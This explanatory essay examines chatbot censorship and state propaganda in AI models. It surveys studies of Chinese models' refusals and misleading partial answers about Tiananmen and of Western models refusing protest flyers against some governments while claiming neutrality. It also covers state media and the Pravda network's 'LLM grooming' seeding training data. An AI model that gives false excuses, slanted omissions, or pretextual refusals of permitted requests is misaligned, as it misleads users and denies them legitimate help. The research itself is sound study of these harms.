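The philosopher Thomas Carson describes half-truths as true statements that emphasize facts favoring one interpretation and ignore or play down those favoring another. They work because of Grice's principle that listeners assume they have heard everything relevant. But every statement leaves things out, and a paragraph about the French Revolution can't mention every execution. An omission misleads only if the missing fact would change the conclusion that people naturally draw from the rest, and that conclusion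 depends on what they asked. A chatbot can leave out the 1989 crackdown when it gives subway directions to Tiananmen Square, but not when it explains why the square is famous.

Declining to answer can also mislead. If a chatbot answers questions about Napoleon and tax law but claims to know nothing about a major event in Beijing, users may conclude that the event never happened.

### Four replies about Tiananmen Square

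Suppose a government forbids chatbots to describe the killings, and a student asks one of them what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The model has the information, but the company has trained it to give one of these replies:

- *Open refusal:* The chatbot says that the law prevents it from discussing the subject.
- *False excuse:* The chatbot says that it has no information about any such event.
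- *Change of subject:* The chatbot describes the square's monuments and the daily flag-raising ceremony.
- *Partial account:* The chatbot says that students occupied the square that spring to call for political reform, that the government declared martial law in May, and that the last protesters had left by the morning of June 4. All of this is true, but the reply doesn't mention that troops killed people in the surrounding streets.

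| Reply | Ross (2002), and Bonard and colleagues | Marlin | Jowett and O'Donnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| False excuse | Yes, if someone means it to persuade | Yes | Yes |
| Change of subject | Only if it can pass for an answer | Only if it can pass for an answer | Arguable |
| Partial account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The open refusal has no epistemic defect, because what it tells the student is true. Her judgment is less informed than it could be, but she knows this and can look elsewhere. The government's effort to limit what the public knows may be deliberate and systematic, as Jowett and O'Donnell's definition of propaganda requires, but this reply doesn't push her toward any view of the protests.

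The false excuse is defective, but its purpose is less certain. The government may want students to conclude that there is nothing to find, while the engineer who chose the wording may only have wanted to end the conversation.

In Grice's example of changing the subject, a guest at a tea party calls a woman an old bag and, after an appalled silence, another guest says the weather has been delightful. Everyone understands that the second guest is refusing to discuss the insult. The student would probably understand the reply about the flag-raising ceremony in the same way. But a tourist who had asked only what the square is known for might think the reply was complete, and would then be as badly misled as a reader of the partial account.

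Like Walton's wartime bulletin, the partial account uses accurate sentences that leave a false impression, here that the protest ended peacefully. It is propaganda under every definition in the table, but a researcher who counts refusals would record it as a normal answer.

Any of these replies could meet Hyska's condition that the message affects people's capacity to act together. Even the open refusal might meet it, as a display of state control like Huang's hard propaganda. But visible censorship can also provoke people. William Hobbs and Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users got software to bypass the block and then used it to visit other forbidden sites. A government that fears this reaction has reason to prefer the partial account.

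### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

Pan and Xu measured refusals and wrong answers separately. In June 2023, they assembled 145 questions about Chinese politics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. Most of the models dated from 2023, but they tested DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

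When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. Switching to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, which suggests gaps in Chinese-language training text explain only part of the result.

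An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct one. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

These answers were wrong in different ways. Asked about Chinese internet censorship, one model said the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" to create a clean space for the public, and didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites. This answer is partial and adds an official justification, so it is a strong candidate for propaganda under Ross's definition. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That hides who he was, but it could be soft bullshit from a model that had little information about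 him.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for information that appeared in the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 writes out first but not in its final answer. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. Only 12 requests failed outright, four with the message "Content Exists Risk" and eight with a blank reply. In another 72 cases, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

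Those 72 cases are better evidence that R1 changed the subject than that it withheld particular facts, because Qiu and colleagues only counted keywords. A model often begins its reasoning by restating the question, so the topic's words can appear there even if the reasoning contains no other information about it. An answer can also discuss the topic without using those words.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared the answer it wrote with R1's. V3's answers often included words missing from R1's, such as "transparency", "fact" and "government". But the same was true of "suggestion" and "improve", so V3 may sometimes have been reviewing the reasoning as a piece of writing. On general topics, R1 used a few words more often than V3, including "innovation" and "enhance". The researchers connect these words with propaganda because they are among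 the most frequent in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Such ordinary words are weak evidence, and the researchers recommend more targeted tests.

### Does a limit on refusals encourage misleading answers?

Because China's testing standard limits refusals, a company that can't allow a candid answer may have its chatbot change the subject, give a partial account or state the official line. The limit could replace open refusals with misleading answers, even though it appears to protect access to information.

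*DeepSeek for healthcare* describes a substituted answer about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province. When researchers asked about the poisoning, DeepSeek supported the suppression of protesting parents and defended restrictions on press coverage as a way to prevent false information and "unnecessary social panic". An open refusal would have told the user less about the restrictions, but it wouldn't have argued for them.

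Some evidence fits the idea that inspectors encourage such substitutions. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, which said the regulator's audits focused on "ensuring high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's 2025 model also refused less often than BaiChuan's 2023 model and gave more answers that were completely inaccurate. But different companies made these models, and ChatGLM refused even less often than DeepSeek while being no less accurate than BaiChuan.

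Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. Pan and Xu reported a 36 percent refusal rate for DeepSeek, while Qiu and colleagues found refusals on fewer than 2 percent of topics in the same year. Pan and Xu counted short stock phrases as refusals, while Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies. Qiu and colleagues also asked for a comment, which may have been easier to give than an answer to a direct question. Researchers could study the limit's effect by putting the same questions to one company's models before and after the limit applied, but even then, customer complaints might explain a fall in refusals.

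The limit on refusals can also help users, because it gives companies a reason to correct mistaken ones. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Pan and Xu point out that politically informed people often ask sensitive questions just to test a chatbot, whereas less informed people want the facts. Less informed people benefit most when a chatbot stops refusing harmless questions, but they are also least able to notice when an answer leaves things out.

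### Refusing to write a protest flyer

Chatbots also refuse to help people express political views they already hold. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board through a trust, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

In March 2026, the Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about authorities in ten jurisdictions. It chose five that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The targets in each jurisdiction were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. The Board repeated every request five times,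 in English, from an internet address in Australia. Software sorted the replies into refusals and acceptances, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample.

The models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the rate for China was 45 percent. After allowing for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board calculated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. This estimate is imprecise because there were only ten jurisdictions, and its confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27.

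The average hides large differences between models. The Board gives these rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
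| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Google's two models gave very different results, so a company's home country or general principles can't be the whole explanation. Local law doesn't fully explain the refusals either, because Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, but only 7.5 percent of those about the other jurisdictions that allow it. Its refusals may depend as much on how contentious a place is as on the place's laws.

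The Board also asked the models for opinions, which they declined to give 41 percent of the time for each group. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a favorable opinion of the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about China, an expressed viewpoint that a refusal rate would not measure.

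The study's main limitation is that it examined only outputs, so the Board can't say whether training data, safety training, legal caution or government pressure caused the difference. It also used few prompts and tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, which is different from using a consumer app. It counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, although most refusals were explicit.

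The flyer request is also a weak test of the Board's warning that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help than other protesters. The prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the target jurisdiction itself. A model normally receives the text of a request but not the sender's internet address, so the natural reading was that someone would hand out the flyer in Riyadh, for example. A fairer test would mention a protest in Brisbane.

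### User safety and the developers' silence

This weakness makes user safety a more plausible explanation. Thailand can imprison people for up to 15 years for insulting the king, so a flyer against him could seriously harm whoever distributes it. Several models mentioned such dangers when they refused. Answers to the opinion questions also give this explanation some support. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent for permissive governments.

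However, a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused its answer, and protecting users doesn't explain all the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, even though Turkey enforces laws against such criticism. Refusing to write a flyer about Taiwan protects nobody from prosecution there. A chatbot could also write the flyer, warn the user about the law, and let them decide whether to take the risk.

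The developers have not offered this defense or any other. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the study and got no immediate replies (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*). Suzor, who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate due diligence, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

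The Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, nevertheless described the pattern as "censorship by proxy that goes across borders", according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026). The phrase fits the possible effect on users. Under Pan and Xu's narrower definition, though, a restriction is censorship only if a government compels it. The study has no evidence that Thailand or Saudi Arabia compelled an American developer to do anything.

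Some of the reasons the chatbots gave for refusing were false, whatever caused the refusals. Claude Sonnet refused to write flyers against Turkey's president, saying it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it didn't follow that rule for Trump. Gemini 3 Pro called itself "neutral" while refusing to criticize Xi, then wrote the flyers against Trump. Claiming neutrality while treating governments unequally resembles Stanley's undermining propaganda, but his account also requires a political purpose, which nobody has shown here. Users could still wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial.

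The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. Anthropic made a comparable change outside politics in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 model had been switching to a less capable model when people used it to build their own AI, and that the company agreed to make this safeguard visible after researchers complained.

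### Does refusing to write criticism differ from refusing to inform?

A chatbot's refusal to write a political flyer seems less serious than its refusal to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, at least in its effect on what people can know. When a print shop turns down a flyer, the customer's beliefs don't change. She still knows what she wants to say and can write it herself or go to another shop. But a library that removes every book about a massacre affects what its readers can know, and they may never discover that anything is missing.

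Some refusals to answer come from companies rather than governments and serve no political cause. In an early test of five Western chatbots, Google's Gemini declined 10 of 20 controversial prompts and Grok declined none, according to Quartz's *What AI chatbots won’t tell you*. The prompts included whether Taiwan is part of China and whether Trump instigated the riot of January 6, 2021. Quartz attributes such caution to the companies' public relations goals. A company that withholds answers to avoid embarrassment may not be trying to make users believe anything, in which case it doesn't meet Ross's condition that propaganda be intended to persuade.

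Hyska's condition makes the flyer more important, because a flyer helps strangers find one another and act together, which an accurate account of an old protest may never do. The Board found that models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and some refusals mentioned the danger of encouraging political action. If chatbots readily help people organize against some governments and not others, they could affect group agency without misinforming anyone. One refusal will rarely stop a protest, because people can write a flyer themselves in a few minutes. But many apps run on the same few models, so a protester who tries a different app may get the same refusal.

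## Can a chatbot spread propaganda that its maker never chose?

A chatbot can absorb a government's position from state-controlled news in its training text, even if its developer received no order and made no decision about the subject. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this already affects ChatGPT and Claude. The article contains six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 countries.

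The researchers, including Margaret Roberts, who wrote *Censored*, began with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects for publication. The first contains 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, some of them commercial, apparently printed on the central government's instructions between 2012 and 2022. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

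### State text in the training data

In the first study, the researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by their sequences of five words. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers of times that sequence *i* appears in two documents, their similarity is

Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²),

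which runs from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical counts. Two pages with 500 different sequences each, 100 of them shared, would score 100/500, or 0.2. The researchers counted anything from 0.2 up as a match. When two assistants read pairs just above that threshold, one judged that 86 percent involved copying and the other 95 percent.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name. The article compares the total number of matches with the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own website, a ratio of 41 to 1. Using text matching for both is a fairer comparison and gives a ratio of 12 to 1.

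Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Official wording had spread to other pages, most of which shared only some passages with the official articles. A developer that blocked the Party's newspapers would therefore still train its model on much of their text.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized official phrases. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. This is good evidence that the official wording was in the models' training data, but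 not of which sources it came from, since foreign newspapers also reproduce official wording when they quote Chinese officials.

### Does the text change the answers?

In the third study, an experiment, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted articles, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same years, or general web pages without state-coordinated text. They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 questions about China. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

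If the added text had no effect, the new version would give the more favorable answer in about half the comparisons. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so in almost 80 percent of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but by less. Japanese answers shifted too, probably because written Japanese shares many characters with Chinese.

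Answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change was. The original model answered yes, because the central government holds the power, and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages also answered yes. The version trained on ordinary state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news also answered no, adding that China's socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" and that "China is a democratic country".

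This is the strongest causal evidence in the article, because the versions differed only in the text the researchers added. But they added the official text at the end of pretraining, and later training text tends to influence models more. In a commercial model's training data, it would be mixed with far more text. The effect also appeared in Llama 3.1, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

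Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models. If Chinese official text has influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, they asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. On average, 75.3 percent of the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favorable. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce.

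Another model judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favorable in Chinese, while those about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer websites. The difference between the languages remained. The researchers also sampled Chinese users' political requests to ChatGPT and found that half were for help with writing, such as school essays, so a slant in the answers can reach people who never used the chatbot.

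Even if all these results are correct, state media may not have caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may be more favorable to China, as French writers may be to France. Waight and colleagues recognize this problem, and their experiment partly addresses it, since scripted news had more effect than general Chinese text. But the general text also had some effect, and the studies of commercial models can't separate the two influences. Censorship makes them even harder to separate, because what looks like spontaneous public opinion may only be what censors left online.

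The effect also doesn't fully explain the differences between Chinese and American models. When the researchers compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, R1's answers were more favorable to China on 99 percent of the questions. Both models had probably learned from official Chinese text, so R1's much greater slant suggests that its developer added to it or trained the model on a very different mix of text.

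### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study covered countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Iceland, which makes it easier to connect a language with one government's media. The researchers asked the models roughly 134 questions per country about its leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom. The less free a country's press, the more favorable the models' answers tended to be in its own language. For countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the languages or were slightly more critical in the national language.

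This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Their languages may have fewer web pages, and models generally work less well in such languages. To check whether the models were simply more positive in certain languages, the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, and the pattern didn't appear. That rules out general positivity as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from official articles and how much from citizens' fear of criticizing their leaders.

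Most of the models in the six studies date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with newer models on a companion website, and the main results held. Every newer model was still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and memorization of official phrases had increased. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favorable where there was less press freedom, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

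Several of the researchers have financial or professional ties to AI companies. One owns shares or has other interests in Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, and took a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the article. It may suit these companies if slanted answers are blamed on the web rather than on their own decisions. But the researchers also urge developers to examine their training data more carefully, and have published their code so that others can check the results.

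### "Laundering" state rhetoric

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars would broadly describe state-coordinated media as propaganda. They avoid the word because people can use it as a "political cudgel" against media they oppose. But they also write that models are "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text". The journalist Hendrix (2026) pairs laundering with propaganda in the title *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, and tells readers to expect their chatbots to "parrot propaganda, perhaps imperceptibly".

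Avoiding the word makes sense given what the researchers measured. They identified articles by who scripted or selected them, not by whether they were false. An accurate report on a new railway would count if the government had scripted it. A more favorable answer also isn't necessarily a worse one. A Chinese official could say that Llama's original answer about autocracy was biased and that the added text corrected it. Most political scientists would disagree, but showing that the new answer has an epistemic defect requires an argument about China's political system, not just a count of which answers are more favorable.

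"Laundering" is hardly more neutral. A money launderer knowingly hides where criminal proceeds came from, whereas Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional. The comparison fits the effect on readers better. They can take the source into account when they read an editorial in the *People's Daily*, but may trust the same claim more when it comes from an American company's chatbot, because the company has no obvious reason to praise the Chinese government.

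But models separate nearly everything they learn from its source, including the boiling point of water. This matters only when knowing the source would reasonably change how much a reader trusts the claim. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health communication about vaccine schedules influences models in much the same way. Governments wrote much of that text, but few people would call this laundering, because most readers would trust the advice at least as much if they knew who wrote it.

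### The newspaper and the planted story

Suppose an embassy's press officer writes a misleading article about a border dispute and sends it to a provincial newspaper under the name of an invented journalist. The editor believes it and prints it. Ross could call the article propaganda, because the press officer is using a defective message to persuade the public on behalf of a state. Printing it in good faith doesn't make the editor a propagandist, though he may have been careless. His innocence doesn't make the article harmless either, because the press officer needed an honest newspaper to print it.

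An editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, described chatbots similarly in Lawfare. She wrote that chatbots that failed to recognize Russian sites posing as local American newspapers were "unwittingly amplifying" the sites' stories. If the comparison is right, a chatbot can spread propaganda without anyone at its developer intending to, and without the model intending anything.

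The comparison to a newspaper fits some cases better than others. The newspaper prints the press officer's own words, whereas a chatbot usually composes a new answer from patterns in many texts. When a model completes a scripted phrase almost word for word, it is reasonable to say the government's message has reached another reader. When it is only a little more favorable to Chinese institutions when answering in Chinese, no one can identify a particular official's message in the answer. The influence may be just as strong, but it comes from the limited range of views in the texts the model learned from rather than from one planted message.

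The press officer also wanted to reach the newspaper's readers, whereas officials who scripted Chinese news in 2013 wanted to reach Chinese newspaper readers and can't have been thinking of someone who would consult ChatGPT ten years later. Jowett and O'Donnell's definition, which requires a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions, covers the original articles but does not clearly cover the chatbot's answers. A poster still seems to be propaganda when a tourist it wasn't designed for walks past, since it stays the same whoever looks at it. This is much less clear for a chatbot's answer that no official wrote or saw.

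Hyska's definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the answer. An answer that makes a government look more popular than it is might meet her condition by discouraging the government's opponents. Quaranto and Stanley could also count such an answer as propaganda, as they do the news coverage that Herman and Chomsky describe. Under a definition based on intent, it may be best to say that the chatbot has picked up a slant from propaganda, which leaves open whether its own answers are propaganda.

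### Pages written for machines

Some publishers seem to target chatbots. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, discusses a Russian operation called the Pravda network. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to attract human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". In a NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated false claims from the network.

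If that description of the network's purpose is correct, the case is much closer to the planted article, because somebody is using the chatbot to try to persuade its users. When the claims are false and political, the answers that repeat them meet Ross's conditions for propaganda, and the developer is like the deceived editor.

Evidence that the network is trying this tactic doesn't show that it works. A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it in pretraining, as the grooming theory supposes, or found it in a web search a few seconds earlier. Auditors who see only the answers can't always tell which. The network may also succeed because nobody else has written about the subject. A search for a made-up scandal about a made-up official will mostly find the pages promoting it, even if there are only a few.

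Some evidence supports this last explanation. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues tested models on false stories that had received little credible coverage. The models rejected 93 percent of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so the fact-checks may not have caused the whole difference. Still, if one good article can make a chatbot reject a story, the number of false articles can't be the only factor.

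### Why the tests disagree

Published tests of planted content and state media in chatbots seem to contradict one another. The main reason is that they count different things.

| Test | Questions | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | Nearly 600 prompts on 19 false stories from a Russian network | Answers that repeated the story | About a third |
| FDD, late 2025 | About 180, on three international conflicts | Answers that cited state-aligned media | 57 percent |
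| ISD | 300, in five languages | Answers with Russian state-attributed content | 18 percent |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 30, on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, put to six chatbots | Answers that failed to challenge the story | 12 of 180, or about 7 percent |

The highest figure comes from a March memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Israel and Hamas, Ukraine and Russia, and Taiwan and China, and ended each question with "Cite your sources." The most frequent sources in the answers included Al Jazeera, Pravda, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and *China Daily*. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (FDD, 2026), the transcript of an event about the findings, one of FDD's directors said that authoritarian governments were optimizing propaganda "for AI consumption". FDD campaigns against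 several of those governments, so the result supports its case for treating them as a threat.

A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, however. One that explains China's position on Taiwan may reasonably link to a Chinese state newspaper and also say that Taiwan's government disagrees. The figure also counts everything from these outlets as propaganda, whatever the individual article says. The memo did identify a real imbalance, which an article in CyberScoop attributes partly to price. Al Jazeera and the English-language outlets of Russia and China are free to read, whereas many independent newspapers charge, so a chatbot may cite a state broadcaster simply because it can open the page.

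The test by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard measured whether chatbots accepted false stories. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots corrected false stories about three-quarters of the time overall. Most of the other answers challenged the story in some way without fully debunking it.

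Search engines did worse, with 18 failures on 120 pages of results. A page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information. Because that standard was easy to meet, the chatbots' better result is more impressive. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions where they appeared.

NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it has an interest in showing that false stories are a problem. NPR competes with chatbots for people who want news. A result this favorable to chatbots ran against both organizations' interests, which makes it somewhat more credible. Google also did well but objected that the questions were "rare" and that many failed answers still offered useful links.

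The two results are compatible because a chatbot can cite state media while rejecting what they say. NPR found that the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned outlets about as often as search engines listed them. When asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition for the president's resignation, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. That answer told the user where the claim came from, which is the opposite of laundering it. But retrieval can also lead a chatbot to name the wrong source. Meta AI attributed an untrue claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

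The wording of the questions also matters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which works against disinformation and extremism, found Russian state-attributed content in just over 10 percent of answers to neutral questions but in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views. NewsGuard's 2024 test included prompts from an imaginary "malign actor" who wanted help producing disinformation (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). A chatbot that complies with such a prompt has failed to resist misuse, but it hasn't deceived the person who asked.

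None of this contradicts the results in *Nature*. NPR asked only in English, where the influence of Chinese official text seems weakest, and about recent, checkable events. A chatbot can correctly say who shelled a monastery and still describe a government more favorably in one language than in another, and fact-checking won't correct that difference in wording.

### State media in 114 languages

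*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldStateMedia, a dataset released in October that allows a broader comparison. The team took 118 million state media articles from large public collections of training text and labeled each outlet as controlled or editorially independent. State media here include the BBC as well as Russia's RT. Most of the team worked at American universities. The lead author did the research at the University of Pennsylvania but now works for Google, which builds a chatbot and a search engine.

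Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. But state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages over the same period. The controlled outlets' share rose sharply after 2024 mainly because independent broadcasters began to block the programs that collect web text, to protect their work from AI companies.

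The results also depend on how outlets are classified. The United States has the most English pages, and 58 percent of them come from state-controlled outlets, because Voice of America and its sister stations were reclassified as state-controlled in 2025. A study that counted every citation of a state-controlled outlet as propaganda would have to count citations of these stations too.

State media's share is much larger in some smaller languages, reaching 7.8 percent of web pages in Belarusian and 17.8 percent in Uyghur. In Chinese it is 0.2 percent, far below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different collections, but much of the gap is probably because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also found official wording that other sites had copied.

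Li and colleagues then tested what happens when a model retrieves such articles. They used 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the countries involved. When a question was in one country's language and the model read only that country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims. The effect was largest when the articles were in English, the language governments use to address foreigners. When the model read state media from all the claimants, its answers became more consistent across languages.

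Retrieving state media also reduced agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and increased it in 2. The researchers treat this as a loss of accuracy, which is debatable for territorial disputes. They used older models, including GPT-4o, and gave them no other sources. Current chatbots search more widely, so the experiment shows how a model responds to one-sided results but not how often users get them.

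### When the developer finds out

According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the model's developers excluded websites on lists of known disinformation sources and websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They also filtered Russian text on certain subjects. They argue that keeping the material would teach the model one-sided content, including justifications for attacking another country. This filtering steers the model and relies partly on a government's judgment of which publishers to exclude, although the developers present it as their own choice.

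Such filtering can make a model worse at a language with little other text. Controlled outlets supply about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in Li and colleagues' data. A model trained without those pages would have less Uyghur to learn from and might write it badly, but if they are kept, it would learn much of the language from text that governments control.

Either decision affects how far the developer can claim to be an unwitting carrier. The newspaper editor had a good excuse the first time, but not after a colleague showed him that the journalist didn't exist. Bonard and colleagues ask whether the people behind a message should have known that it was misleading, and a developer that has read these studies at least knows where to look. It can't inspect every sentence a model learns from, and it may be unable to remove a small remaining slant. But if it finds a serious distortion that it could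 correct and leaves it in place to avoid the expense or to avoid annoying a government, it has chosen to give users that distorted viewpoint.

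## Do Western chatbots take political sides?

In most tests, American chatbots' answers lean left on American political questions. This is evidence of a slant, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the companies wanted one. Results also differ on which chatbots lean most, largely because the tests measure different things. Some use questionnaires or readers' ratings of the answers, while others count the arguments in each answer or compare the help a chatbot gives to people on opposite sides.

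### Political quizzes

Researchers began by giving chatbots quizzes written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula converts the choices into two scores, one from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Early studies usually placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left.

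Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much such results depended on forcing the model to choose. They gave ten models the statements and the four options but didn't insist on an answer. Four models never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often did so only about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides. A researcher who adds "You have to pick one of the four options" therefore gets an opinion that the model might not have given an ordinary user.

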